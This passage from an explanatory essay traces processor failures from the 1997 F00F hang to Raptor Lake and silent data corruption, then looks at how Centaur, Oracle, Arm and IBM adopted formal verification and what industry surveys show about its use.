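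By 2016, according to O'Leary, Intel was using formal tools besides equivalence checking across the chip. Engineers looked for bugs in individual blocks and their connections with programs that search for violations over a limited number of steps, and they used model checkers to explore designs for cache protocols before anyone wrote RTL. But only arithmetic had clear mathematical specifications. For most other functions, engineers still used English, tables and diagrams to describe what the chip should do.

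## Later failures in shipped chips and what each changed, 1997 to 2026

The best-known chip failures since the 1994 recall happened outside the arithmetic circuits that Intel and AMD had learned to prove correct. Some were logic errors, which a proof could in principle have caught. Others were leaks of secret data that didn't violate the specification, or circuits that wore out. The cost of a failure depended largely on whether the maker could repair chips that customers already owned.

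### Patches and published errata

The Pentium Pro was the first processor Intel could repair after sale, by replacing parts of its microcode. Gwennap (1997) reports that Intel originally meant this feature only for debugging but had since used it several times to correct minor bugs. Gwennap thought the feature might one day save Intel from a recall.

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* describes how such a patch works. Most microcode sits in permanent memory. A small rewritable memory holds patches and the triggers that mark where the processor should leave the permanent microcode. When a program uses an instruction with a faulty routine, the trigger matches the start of that routine and the processor runs the patch instead. The patch might correct the instruction's inputs and then return to the original routine. Programmers worked around the Pentium's division error in much the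 same way, but they had to change one program at a time, whereas a microcode patch might have worked for all programs at once.

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) says the division error "arguably motivated" chip makers to develop microcode updates. Gwennap's account suggests a weaker link, because Intel designed the feature for a different purpose and the recall may only have shown that it had another use.

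Patches have limits. The rewritable memory is small and loses its contents when the power goes off, so the operating system or the BIOS, the software that starts the machine, must load the patch again at every start. Owners who update neither don't get the repair. A patch also can't rewire a faulty circuit; it can only work around it or switch it off.

Intel also kept its promise to publish errata. Gwennap notes in another article that Intel released a list for the Pentium Pro within days of the chip's introduction. The list contained 30 problems, and Intel had fixed 10 of them in the current version. Intel's main competitors still kept their lists private.

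AMD later published its errata too. AMD's (2008) revision guide for its Phenom and Opteron processors also lists 30, and AMD planned no fix for eight. Two are arithmetic errors. A whole-number division "followed closely by other divide instructions" could give a wrong result. In a mode that should replace very small numbers with zero, converting a number from 64 to 32 bits could return the smallest normal number instead. AMD left the conversion error in place because people who choose that mode have already accepted less precise results. AMD proved a whole-number divider correct only later.

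Errata are now routine. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of design errors that its maker discovers after shipment. The *RemembERR* database covers public errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Many of its 2,563 entries are duplicates, and removing them leaves 743 distinct errata for Intel and 385 for AMD. *ISAAC* (October 2025) put the two companies' combined total at over 2,600. Its examples include two faults of a kind that rarely reaches the news. An Intel processor can save a floating-point data pointer incorrectly under rare conditions, and an AMD processor can miss a debugging signal when a write to memory crosses a certain boundary.

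### Logic errors that software could contain

In November 1997, internet users learned that a single instruction could freeze a Pentium. The instruction, CMPXCHG8B, compares eight bytes in memory with a value inside the processor. A prefix called LOCK reserves the memory bus while the instruction runs, so nothing else can change the data. The bytes F0 0F C7 C8 encode an illegal locked version that names a register instead of a memory address. The processor should jump to the operating system's handler for invalid instructions instead of freezing.

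The processor reads a table in memory to find that handler, and the Pentium wrongly treated this read as locked. The bus then blocked all other traffic until a matching locked write arrived. None came, so the processor stopped until someone restarted the computer.

Ordinary software didn't contain this instruction, but any user of a shared computer could write a program that did. Intel had defended the division error by estimating how rarely dangerous inputs occur, but such estimates are useless when someone deliberately chooses the inputs. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, an essay by an engineer who had worked for a maker of Intel-compatible processors, makes this point about security bugs in general. It describes a similar hang from 2015, in which one customer's virtual machine could trap an Intel server's microcode in an endless loop and freeze the server for everyone else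 using it.

Intel could not update the Pentium's microcode, but it avoided a recall because operating systems could prevent the hang. One of Intel's workarounds split the table of handlers across two pages of memory and marked the first page as absent. When the processor tried to read the entry for invalid instructions, it found the page missing and went to the second page for the handler for missing pages. These extra memory accesses released the bus. Intel listed the fault as erratum 81 for the Pentium and corrected it in a later version of the chip.

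A proof could have caught this error. Intel's documentation already defined the correct behaviour, and a model checker can test a property such as "a locked read is always followed by a locked write". But someone would have had to think of checking that property for illegal instructions, in a model that included both the bus and the exception-handling logic.

#### AMD's translation-buffer erratum

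AMD's best-known erratum caused more trouble because the workaround slowed the processor. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables in memory. It keeps recent translations in a translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Each page table entry covers one page of memory and has an "accessed" bit and a "dirty" bit, which record whether a program has used or changed that page.

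When a processor core sets one of these bits, it should read the entry, change it and write it back as one indivisible step. According to AMD's guide, the Phenom and the quad-core Opteron left a brief gap in which another operation could place the old version of the entry in the shared L3 cache before the new version reached the core's own L2 cache. Two cores could then see different versions of the entry. According to AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained*, the computer might lock up or, worse, corrupt data without warning.

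AMD's BIOS workaround stopped the TLB from looking for table entries in the cache, so the processor had to fetch them from much slower main memory. The patch cut performance by about 10%, according to eWeek's *AMD Phenom, Barcelona Chips Hit by Lock-up Bug*. According to a report quoted in PC Perspective's *choosing the lesser of two evils* (2007), AMD stopped shipping quad-core Opterons to most customers but kept selling Phenoms. AMD's first statements had also led many people to think the fault affected only the 2.4 GHz Phenom, when it affected every model, according to the same report. The next version of the chip moved a changed entry straight from L2 to L3, with very little loss of speed.

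Model checkers are well suited to finding this kind of fault. Kurshan's tool had found an error in the Pentium's cache protocol in 1990. But a checker could have found AMD's error only if its model covered the translation logic as well as both caches, because the fault arose from how they interacted.

#### The feature Intel switched off

In 2014 Intel dealt with a logic error by removing the feature that contained it. Programs that do several things at once normally use locks to stop one thread from changing data while another is using it. Intel's Haswell processors offered an alternative called transactional memory, or TSX. A thread could go ahead without waiting for the lock while the processor checked for conflicts. If another thread interfered, the processor undid the first thread's work, and that thread then took the lock.

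Cutress (2014) reported in *Intel Disables TSX Instructions* that a software developer outside Intel had found a fault in TSX. Intel confirmed the fault and issued microcode that disabled TSX on all Haswell processors then on the market and on the first Broadwell processors. Cutress took this as a sign that no workaround was possible. Intel advised server customers who needed TSX to wait for a later chip.

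Intel didn't recall any processors, so the loss fell on customers. *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?* is by a customer who had chosen his processor partly because it had TSX, so that he could debug software that used it. He had to either upgrade early or refuse microcode updates and hope he would never need another fix. Most people lost nothing, because few consumer programs used the feature. In 2021 Intel issued another update that turned TSX off by default on some later processors, including 8th and 9th generation Core chips.

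In principle, engineers can specify transactional memory exactly, by requiring the same outcome as if the threads had taken turns. But Intel's erratum describes the cause of the fault only as "a complex set of internal timing conditions and system events", which is too vague to show whether a proof of manageable size would have exposed the fault.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the limits of a specification

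The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in January 2018, showed that a processor could meet its specification and still reveal secret data, because the specification covered the results of instructions but not how long they took.

Both attacks exploit the way processors work ahead. When a program reaches a branch whose direction isn't yet known, the processor predicts the direction and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the program's registers and memory unchanged. But data fetched during the discarded work may remain in the cache, which makes the next read of that data faster.

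Suppose a secret byte has the value 83. While the processor is working ahead, an attacker gets it to read the byte and use the value as a position in a table with 256 entries. The processor fetches entry 83, then discards the result because these steps should not have run. However, entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each entry and learns that the byte is 83, because the cached entry comes back fastest.

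In Meltdown, the first read is one that the program has no permission to make. The processor does refuse it, but by then it may have passed the value on to the next instructions. Bar Kama and Kaivola explain why a functional proof would not object. The specification for a read from memory is likely to have this form:

if the read causes no fault, the result is the value stored at that address; otherwise, the result can be anything.

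Because the specification allows any value after a fault, it allows the secret. Engineers can't just delete the exception, because reads fail for many reasons, and in many of those cases the stored value never reaches the result. A safer specification would require a harmless dummy value after a fault. Bar Kama and Kaivola quote researchers who found that this change alone would block Meltdown-type leaks.

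Timing is harder to specify. A functional proof shows that each run, taken alone, gives the right answer, but a proof of secrecy has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that an attacker would observe the same thing in both, including how long each step takes. Chip and operating-system makers blocked the known attacks with updates, some of which slowed computers, and later changed their designs.

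#### Searching for leaks with symbolic simulation

Bar Kama and Kaivola write that the attacks made security a greater concern in Intel's validation work. Since nobody can foresee every way of exploiting a secret, they wanted to stop secrets from spreading inside the chip. They began with the execution cluster, where Intel already had specifications and symbolic simulations for every microinstruction.

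The cluster can't tell which data is secret. It does have a clear record of which data each microinstruction should use, so they treated everything else as secret. Their rule was that for each microinstruction there must be some function *f* such that, whenever it runs,

*wb* = *f*(*src*),

where *src* is its input data and *wb* is its result. They didn't have to know what *f* was. If Intel had already proved that a microinstruction gives a fully specified result for every input, the rule held automatically. The danger lay in results that the specification left undefined, because designers could put any value there.

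Power saving made this danger real, because a circuit whose clock is off keeps the data from the last operation. In one of Bar Kama and Kaivola's examples, a microinstruction works on the 16-bit hexadecimal number 215A. The next microinstruction uses only the lower eight bits, so the clock for the upper eight doesn't run. The upper half of its result still contains 21 from the first operation, which might be part of a secret.

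Symbolic simulation can find such leftovers because every variable has a name. If inputs *a₀* to *a₇* and *b₀* to *b₇* enter an 8-bit operation, only those names should appear in the expressions for its result. A program can flag any other name, or an X for "unknown", as suspicious. Engineers then trace each suspicious value back through the circuit, since the simulation starts from states the real chip may never reach.

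The cluster had about 5,000 microinstructions, and the two engineers analysed the roughly 2,000 that use the main result buses.

| Outcome | Share of the 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Result fully specified | 89.4% |
| Result partly or wholly undefined, but no unexpected data found | 8.4% |
| Unexpected data found | 2.2% |

The last row amounts to about 44 microinstructions. They found the first real leak in less than a month. After about two months of work, they had found several ways for data to leak, none of which any other method had detected. In one, a storage element's clock ran only for a particular microinstruction, so the element kept its data afterwards, and a later microinstruction that was not supposed to produce any data passed it on.

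Designers can close such a leak by setting the undefined result to zero or by running the clock for one more tick to clear the old data. If neither is possible, they can restrict how the microcode uses the microinstruction, but later changes to the microcode may undo that protection. Intel dealt with all the leaks before they could cause a security violation in the finished product.

A security failure led Intel to check a new kind of property with formal methods. The work took only two months because Intel had spent two decades building the tools and specifications for arithmetic. The analysis would not have prevented the attacks that prompted it, because it didn't cover the shortcuts that carry results directly from one microinstruction to the next, it tracked where data goes but not how long operations take, and the parts of the processor mainly responsible for Meltdown lie outside the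 execution cluster.

### Circuits that wore out

Intel's next expensive recall after 1994 came in January 2011, when it stopped shipping Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its new Sandy Bridge processors to hard disks and DVD drives. Some of the connections could deteriorate over time, a problem that had nothing to do with the chip's logic.

Intel first estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million, and that it would also lose about $300 million in revenue that quarter. Intel (2011) later gave the final cost as $733 million, charged over three quarters ($311 million, $343 million and $79 million). That was about one and a half times the $475 million of 1994, without adjusting for inflation. But the later charge was easier to absorb, because Intel expected revenue of $11.7 billion in the first quarter of 2011 alone, slightly more than in all of 1994.

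Steve Smith, an Intel vice president, explained the cause to Shimpi (*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, 2011). One transistor in a clock circuit had a very thin insulating layer, and Intel's design gave it too high a voltage. Current leaked through the transistor, and in some chips the leak could grow until four of the six disk connections failed. Shimpi put the chance of failure in normal use at 5% or more over three years. The transistor was an unused leftover from an earlier design, so Intel could disconnect it in new chips by changing a metal layer, but no update could disconnect it in chips already in computers.

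The chip had passed Intel's tests and those of PC makers, according to eWeek's *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money*. Intel tested it again after a few complaints. Reuters' *Intel Chip Flaw Disclosed* (2011) quotes the company as saying the fault appeared only in stress tests. These tests use extra heat and voltage to make a circuit age faster, so engineers can see in days faults that would otherwise take years to appear.

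A proof of logical correctness could not have caught this fault, because such proofs treat each signal as 0 or 1 and assume that every transistor works correctly. In Harrison's terms, the fault lay between the model of the design and the actual system.

The lesson from 1994 that Intel most clearly applied in 2011 was about how to treat customers. It announced the fault within about a week of the new tests and immediately offered to take back the chips, although it believed few consumers were affected. In 1994 it had kept quiet for months and then argued with customers about who needed a replacement.

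#### Raptor Lake

A second ageing fault affected Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, known as Raptor Lake, which began to reach customers in 2022. Owners reported repeated crashes and freezes. *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, by Intel's Hannaford, traced them to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core. High voltage and heat aged this circuit, which changed the share of each clock cycle that the signal spent on. An affected processor then needed a higher voltage to run reliably.

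Hannaford listed four conditions that could cause the damage.

| Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboard settings exceeded Intel's power guidance | Return to Intel's default settings |
| Microcode let the fastest models keep running at high performance when hot | Microcode update, June 2024 |
| Microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode update, August 2024 |
| Microcode and BIOS requested high voltages when the processor had little to do | A further update that included the previous two |

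Three of the four conditions involved faulty microcode, which Intel could replace. But Intel called the August update a "partial mitigation", and an update could not repair a circuit that had already aged. Several customers who commented on Hannaford's announcement said their processors still crashed after the final update, including one who had installed it on the first day. These reports don't establish the cause, but Intel told people with persistent crashes to contact their supplier or Intel's support staff.

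Intel refused to recall the processors. HotHardware's *Intel Extends Warranty For 13th/14th Gen CPUs As Stability Issues Linger* reports that Intel instead extended the warranty on those sold separately in retail boxes from three years to five. Some processors also had a manufacturing fault, in which metal connections oxidised. Intel said it had dealt with the oxidation at the factory in early 2023 and that oxidation had caused only a small number of the crashes. Owners had no practical way to tell which fault their processor had.

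Formal verification could have helped with part of this problem. Engineers could, in principle, prove that microcode never requests more than a given voltage. But to set that limit, they would need to know what voltage the clock circuit can withstand for years, which they can learn only by measuring real circuits.

#### Silent errors in data centres

Some chips are faulty even though their design is correct. *Harpocrates* (Karystinos, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that several companies with very large data centres had recently disclosed silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Other chips of the same design may do the same calculation correctly. A proof that the design is correct applies to a particular chip only if the factory made that chip perfectly and it hasn't changed since.

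Researchers are especially concerned about arithmetic circuits, the part of the processor that Intel and AMD have verified most thoroughly with proofs. Protecting these circuits against physical faults is expensive, and many have no protection at all. The main remedy is more testing of chips already in use. Data-centre operators have done this for years, but the results arrive late and often include little more than the number of defective chips. Karystinos and colleagues, including an engineer from AMD, developed a way to automatically generate programs that expose faulty hardware.

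### What cheap repair did to the case for proof

Proving that a chip has no logic errors is less worthwhile if errors can be repaired after sale. If an error has probability *p* of reaching customers and would then cost *C*, a proof that rules it out saves money on average only if it costs less than *p* × *C*. The 2003 analysis that O'Leary cites put the cost of another division error at $12 billion. At that cost, a proof that removes a one-in-a-thousand risk is worth up to $12 million. If a patch reduced the damage to, say, $12 million, the same proof would be worth up to $12,000.

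The record since 1994 mostly fits this reasoning. The F00F hang, the Phenom erratum and the TSX fault all reached customers, and the makers dealt with them through updates and later chip versions instead of a general recall. Arithmetic is the main exception, and Intel kept using proof as its main check there. A patch can replace the microcode for a complicated instruction, but simple operations such as addition run directly in the circuits.

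Patches have drawbacks, however. AMD's patch slowed its customers' chips, and Intel's removed a feature. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* recounts that after one bug escaped at its author's former employer, a computer maker refused to deal with the company for about five years. Other customers had to retest their products with the patch and complained about the expense. A patchable error may therefore do more harm to a smaller chip maker than to Intel.

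Updates could not fix some later failures. Cougar Point cost more than the 1994 recall, and the Raptor Lake updates came too late for processors that had already aged. These cases suggest that an expensive failure is not enough by itself to move companies towards proof, since both were physical faults that more proofs about logic would not have prevented. The division error was expensive to repair and a proof could have caught it, but none of the later failures clearly met both conditions.

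Any loss of interest in verification may have had other causes. The same essay quotes an anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked in validation at Intel. The commenter said that in late 2013 a senior manager told staff that validation took longer than at Intel's competitors, and that the company could not "live forever in the shadow" of the division error. The essay says the speech could not be confirmed. Other anonymous sources described similar pressure for speed, and some said that formal verification specialists had left at around that time. If these accounts are right, the cause was competition in mobile chips, although managers may accept the risks of less validation more readily when they can patch most errors. Any cutback seems to have spared the proofs of arithmetic, since Bar Kama and Kaivola report that Intel continued them for every Core processor.

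Companies kept checking their designs before manufacture even after they could patch shipped chips. More than a decade after the Pentium Pro, Sarangi and colleagues observed that most of the money and effort spent on design errors still went into validation and testing. But where a patch could deal with whatever simulation missed, companies probably had less reason to pay for formal proof as well.

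The table below compares the failures. A dash in the last column means the maker, in its notice about the fault, announced a repair but no change in how it checks designs.

| Failure | Cost or loss | Repair | Could a proof of the logic have caught it? | Change in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium F00F hang (1997) | Any user could freeze an unpatched computer | Operating-system updates, then a corrected chip | Yes, in principle | — |
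| AMD Phenom and Opteron erratum (2007) | Interrupted server-chip shipments; about 10% of speed with the patch | BIOS update, then a corrected chip | Yes, in principle | — |
| Cougar Point (2011) | $733 million | Replacement hardware | No | — |
| Transactional memory (2014) | Customers lost the feature | Microcode that disabled it | Possibly | — |
| Spectre and Meltdown (2018) | Exposure of secret data; some loss of speed after updates | Software and microcode updates, then new designs | Not with a specification that covered only results | Intel used symbolic simulation to search for leaks |
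| Raptor Lake (2022 to 2024) | Permanently damaged processors; two more years of warranty | Microcode updates to limit further damage; replacement of failed processors | Only the voltage requests, given a known safe limit | — |
| Silent data corruption in data centres | Wrong results without warning | Finding and replacing defective chips | No | Operators test chips already in service |

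## How widely other chip makers adopted formal verification

IBM, Centaur, Oracle and Arm all went on to verify floating-point arithmetic formally, although none of them had a recall like Intel's. They help test whether Intel's 1994 loss made chip makers adopt proof, because if it did, companies that suffered no such loss should have adopted it later, less widely or not at all. AMD is a poor test because it commissioned its first proof within months of the recall.

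### Centaur

Centaur Technology, a company of about a hundred people in Austin, Texas, designed the VIA Nano, a low-power processor that runs the same programs as Intel's. In 2007 its founders asked two specialists, as a trial, to prove the Nano's microcode for floating-point division correct. They did so with ACL2, the theorem prover that AMD had used on the K5. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) describes how Centaur's verification programme grew from there.

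The founders next asked for a proof of the RTL for floating-point addition and subtraction. *Centaur Technology Media Unit Verification*, by Hunt and Swords, reports that the unit could add or subtract four pairs of numbers on every clock tick. The proof ran in under an hour and exposed a bug that affected exactly one pair of 80-bit numbers. A random addition has less than a one in 10⁴⁷ chance of using that pair, so simulation would almost certainly have missed the bug. Customers had practically no chance of encountering it either, so the discovery is weak evidence that proof saved Centaur from an expensive failure.

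The verifiers then verified almost a hundred of the unit's other instructions. After this success, Centaur set up a permanent team, which by 2011 had three employees and several consultants. Slobodová and colleagues believed that no other company invested as much in formal verification relative to its size. Centaur made this investment because checking a processor had become a bigger bottleneck than designing it, and because a commercial formal tool could cost more than $100,000 a year per user. ACL2 was publicly available, so a small team could build its own tools on top of it.

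One of these tools translated the Nano's 600,000 lines of RTL into a form that ACL2 could analyze. This took about twenty minutes, so the team could rerun many of its proofs every night on the current design. The translator also made it easy to look for simple mistakes. For example, if a line combined the signals write3, write3, write1 and write0, the software warned that one write3 should probably be write2.

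AMD's K5 proof had assumed that the circuits beneath the microcode worked correctly, a gap that Centaur later closed. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords built their model of the microcode from the same specifications that Centaur had already proved many of its circuits to meet. They knew of no earlier project that had connected microcode proofs to circuit proofs on a processor this complex.

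A short routine that fills a block of memory shows how the microcode proofs work. On each pass through its loop, the routine stores a value at an address, adds 8 to the address and subtracts 1 from a counter. It stops when the counter reaches 0, which must happen because the counter falls on every pass. The engineers prove one statement about the last pass and another about every earlier pass. ACL2 then combines them by induction to show that, if the counter starts at *n* and the address at *A*, the routine fills *n* places in memory and leaves the address at *A* + 8*n*.

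Centaur used this method on a 54-instruction routine for dividing whole numbers and on about 800 lines of code that unpack compressed data when the processor starts up. The proofs left out much of the processor. The model treated instructions as if they ran strictly in order, which the real chip doesn't do, and Davis and colleagues describe it as far from completely verified.

### Oracle

Oracle, which designed processors for its own servers, was using ACL2 on new division and square-root circuits by 2015. *A Brief Introduction to Oracle's Use of ACL2* (Rager, Ebergen and colleagues, 2015) describes the work as similar in spirit to AMD's and Centaur's.

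The circuits used Goldschmidt's algorithm, as AMD's K7 had. To divide *A* by *B*, the circuit first looks up an approximate reciprocal *T* in a table. If *T* has relative error *u*, then *T* = (1 − *u*)/*B*, and two steps of the algorithm give, in exact arithmetic,

(*A*/*B*)(1 − *u*)(1 + *u*)(1 + *u*²) = (*A*/*B*)(1 − *u*⁴).

An error of 1% in the table therefore shrinks to one part in 100 million after two steps. The real circuit also cuts off the low bits of most products and, like the K5's program, flips bits instead of subtracting, so each step adds a small error. *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report* (Rager, Ebergen and colleagues, 2016) writes the total error as a polynomial in all these small errors, computes the widest range the polynomial could cover, and proves that this range is narrow enough for the final rounding to give the correct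 answer.

With an exact limit on the error, Oracle's engineers could also work out how rough the table could be. Halving a simple table roughly doubles *u* and makes *u*⁴ about sixteen times larger, which is acceptable if the total error stays within the limit. The team cut the division table by 50% and the square-root table by 75%. Besides protecting against errors, proof thus gave Oracle a smaller circuit, a benefit unrelated to fear of a recall. Harrison's proofs at Intel had similarly led to faster division programs.

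The theorem still depended on a correct specification. The IEEE standard is an 80-page document in English, and Rager and colleagues wrote their own version in ACL2 and checked it against millions of Oracle's existing test cases. They limited their proofs to the datapath because they considered the methods needed for control logic too slow for major products with deadlines.

### Arm

The clearest evidence that Intel's loss influenced another company comes from Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, by Pouarz of Mentor Graphics and Agrawal of Arm, opens with the $475 million that the Pentium error cost Intel, then says that the industry no longer has "any appetite" for floating-point bugs. Mentor Graphics sold the tool that the paper describes, so Intel's loss was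 also a good sales argument.

Their second reason was that there were too many cases to simulate. Simulating every pair of 16-bit inputs to one operation takes 150 days of computer time. At that rate, every pair of 32-bit inputs would take about 1.8 billion years.

In 2014 Arm began working with Calypto, which Mentor later bought, to apply a tool called SLEC to Arm's high-end processors, starting with the Cortex-A72. SLEC does sequential equivalence checking, which, unlike ordinary equivalence checking, doesn't require two designs to have matching storage elements. It can compare designs that work differently and take different numbers of clock cycles. Arm used it to compare the RTL with an existing C/C++ program that defined the correct result of each operation.

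Simple operations needed little preparation. Eight new instructions that convert between number formats took about an hour altogether. For 64-bit addition, the engineers sorted each input into one of three groups: ordinary numbers, very small numbers, and special values such as zero and infinity. That gave nine combinations, which took about five hours to check.

Multiplication was too hard to check in one piece, so the engineers used induction. They first let only the lowest two bits of one factor, *a*, vary and kept its other bits at 0. SLEC could then prove that the C program and the RTL gave the same product for any value of the other factor, *b*. Next they freed one more bit of *a* at a time. Turning on bit *N* should add *b*·2ᴺ to the product. For example, turning on bit 2 changes 1 × 3 to 5 × 3, which adds 3·2² = 12. SLEC checked that the C program's answer changed by the right amount,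 and then that the RTL's did. Since the two agreed before the change and changed equally, they also agreed afterwards. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, this took 99 runs and about four hours.

Within two years, Arm and Mentor had proved operations correct on four generations of processors. Those proved on the latest generation included multiplication and division for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and square root and fused multiply-add for 32-bit numbers. Arm used these proofs alongside its existing tests.

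This kind of proof takes less effort than Intel's because Arm doesn't have to write a new mathematical specification. But it guarantees only that the RTL matches the C program. Pouarz and Agrawal trust the program because Arm had used it on many projects. If both contained the same error, the proof would not catch it. Something like this happened on Intel's Core i7, where the RTL and the specification both missed the same intended change.

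### IBM, and why the comparison is imperfect

IBM was probably interested in formal methods before the recall, since Kurshan says it saw around 1990 that designs were outgrowing simulation. The Pentium error then affected IBM as a customer, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers eight days before Intel offered every owner a free replacement. In *Democratization of Formal Verification with Collective Intelligence*, Hanna (2015) counts IBM among the big companies that pioneered formal verification and cites a 2014 paper by IBM engineers on verifying floating-point units automatically. Oracle's team also lists IBM as a user of ACL2.

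Some instructions in IBM's POWER architecture return only an estimate of 1/*x* or 1/√*x*, and any answer within a stated relative error is correct. Two correct designs can therefore give different answers, so engineers have to prove a bound on the error instead of an exact match with a single reference result.

These four companies show that a chip maker can adopt proof without first losing money on a faulty chip. It is harder to say whether they would have done so if Intel had not lost money. All of them could learn from Intel's experience, and Arm's engineer cited it. Centaur and Oracle used a prover that had matured partly through AMD's work on the K5, a project that the Pentium error had prompted. People also moved between companies. Anna Slobodová, the first author of Centaur's 2011 paper, had earlier co-written Intel's paper on the Core i7.

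The order of events fits the idea that the recall brought adoption forward. Intel and its closest rival, AMD, had substantial proofs in the 1990s. Centaur started in 2007, Arm began using SLEC in 2014, and Oracle was proving its dividers by 2015. But the later dates also fit a simpler explanation, that proof became cheaper. Pouarz and Agrawal write that the large tool vendors began offering sequential equivalence checking only in the previous decade. Intel could afford to build its own tools long before that.

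All four companies used proof to check floating-point arithmetic, the part of the processor that had failed at Intel. The recall might have prompted this, but a standard already defines the correct results for floating-point arithmetic, so engineers looking for an easy place to start would have chosen it anyway.

### What the industry surveys count

Processor companies with specialist teams are not typical of the chip industry. The longest series of industry-wide figures comes from a survey commissioned by a tool vendor. Earlier studies had ended in 2004, and Mentor Graphics paid for a new one in 2007 to fill the gap (Siemens, 2013). Wilson Research Group has conducted the survey since 2010. Mentor is now part of Siemens, whose chip-design software business is called Siemens EDA. Foster (2020) explains in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* that the vendor writes the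 questions and analyses the answers.

The published shares seem to show steady growth, but the question changed.

| Survey | Share of projects | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 19% | "Formal verification", which some people may have taken to include equivalence checking |
| 2010 | 29% | The same |
| 2012 | About 32% | Property checking or automatic formal tools, without equivalence checking |
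| 2022 | 35% | Property checking only |

In property checking, engineers state a property of the design and a program tries to prove it, usually by model checking. Automatic formal tools supply the properties to check, such as that a design can never reach a deadlock.

Siemens at first called the rise from 2007 to 2010 "an amazing 53 percent". It later realised that some participants might have answered yes because they used equivalence checking. Siemens' *Part 11*, on the 2012 survey, explains that the new question excluded equivalence checking, and concludes that there is "no meaningful way" to compare the 2012 result with earlier ones. The samples were also small enough that chance alone could account for a difference of three percentage points. According to Foster's slides of the same title (2020), 314 people took part in 2010 and 527 in 2012.

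The 2022 figure of 35% comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which also gives 32% for automatic tools. Many projects use both, so the two shares can't be added. Comparing the 35% with the 32% for 2012 understates growth, because the 2012 figure includes projects that used only automatic tools. Siemens' *Part 9* reports that property checking grew by 4.2% a year between 2012 and 2022, which implies a share of about 23% in 2012.

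Even that growth may not have been steady. In 2020 Foster reported growth of 6.7% a year. If both rates start from the same 2012 figure, the share was about 39% in 2020 and then fell to 35%. Changes in the mix of participants may explain some of this. North America's share of participants dropped by 11 percentage points in 2020, while Europe's and India's rose.

For 2024, Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* quotes growth of about 5.8% a year for property checking and 8.7% for automatic tools. These rates can't simply be added to the earlier series, because Siemens EDA changed how it found survey participants. According to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the company used industry mailing lists until 2022, and since 2024 a sample provider has recruited people and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA advises against treating results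 from before and after the change as measurements of the same population.

Siemens EDA's accounts of the survey disagree on two points. The methodology paper says the wording of recurring questions never changed, but the company had announced a change in 2012. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes recruitment from industry lists in the year when the methodology paper says it ended.

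The vendor left its own customer list out of the survey to avoid bias, but the lists it used until 2022 included members of Verification Academy, its training site. These members are probably more interested in advanced methods than most engineers, so the early figures may be too high for the industry as a whole.

In the 2022 survey, projects with more than 10 million logic gates used property checking significantly more than smaller projects did. This could be because bugs are harder to find by simulation in large designs, or because large projects can more easily pay for specialists, but the survey doesn't separate these explanations.

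The survey also counts projects without measuring how much of each design they verify, so a team that proves one property of one arbiter is counted the same as a team that proves a whole execution cluster. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported formal use to ready-made checks. The share of projects doing full proofs like those at Intel or Centaur is therefore probably much lower than 35%.

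### Fewer chips work the first time

The same survey measures how many versions of a chip a company had to manufacture before one was ready for production. First-silicon success, where the first version is good enough, has become much rarer.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | Sample provider |
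| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

The new recruitment method could explain some of the drop between 2022 and 2024. It can't explain the drops before and after it, from 32% to 24% and from 14% to 5%, because the method didn't change during either. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants who worked on chips of this kind, so 5% is about 16 projects. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex, and a different mix of projects might have produced a higher figure.

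These numbers don't show that formal verification is ineffective, because they don't compare projects that used it with similar projects that didn't. Teams use it most on the largest designs, which are also the hardest to get right. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns against naming any single cause, whether a shortage of engineers, poor methods, tight schedules or larger designs.

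Logic errors are still a major reason for respins, but proofs about logic cannot catch many of the other faults. In 2020, 41% of participants reported flaws in tuning analog circuits, which handle continuous voltages instead of 0s and 1s. In 2022 the five most common causes also included power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield.

Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that failures increasingly arise where different parts of a system meet. It describes a chip that fails when hardware, firmware, power management and security features interact, even though every block is correct and every formal property passes. Different teams may have checked each part separately, and nobody may have written down what the parts assume about one another. Intel's Core i7 had a small version of this problem, a faulty protocol between two clusters.

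This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't prove it. It also suits Siemens, which sells tools for checking whole systems.

### What the recall could have influenced

"Formal verification" covers methods with quite different histories, and the recall is a better explanation for some than for others.

Equivalence checking is now close to universal in large designs and has spread much further than property checking, although the survey's adoption figures exclude it. Equivalence checkers confirm that a circuit still matches its RTL after engineers have made it faster or smaller, which is a different problem from the one that led to the Pentium recall. Companies would have wanted these tools without the recall, even though commercial versions appeared around the same time, in the mid-1990s.

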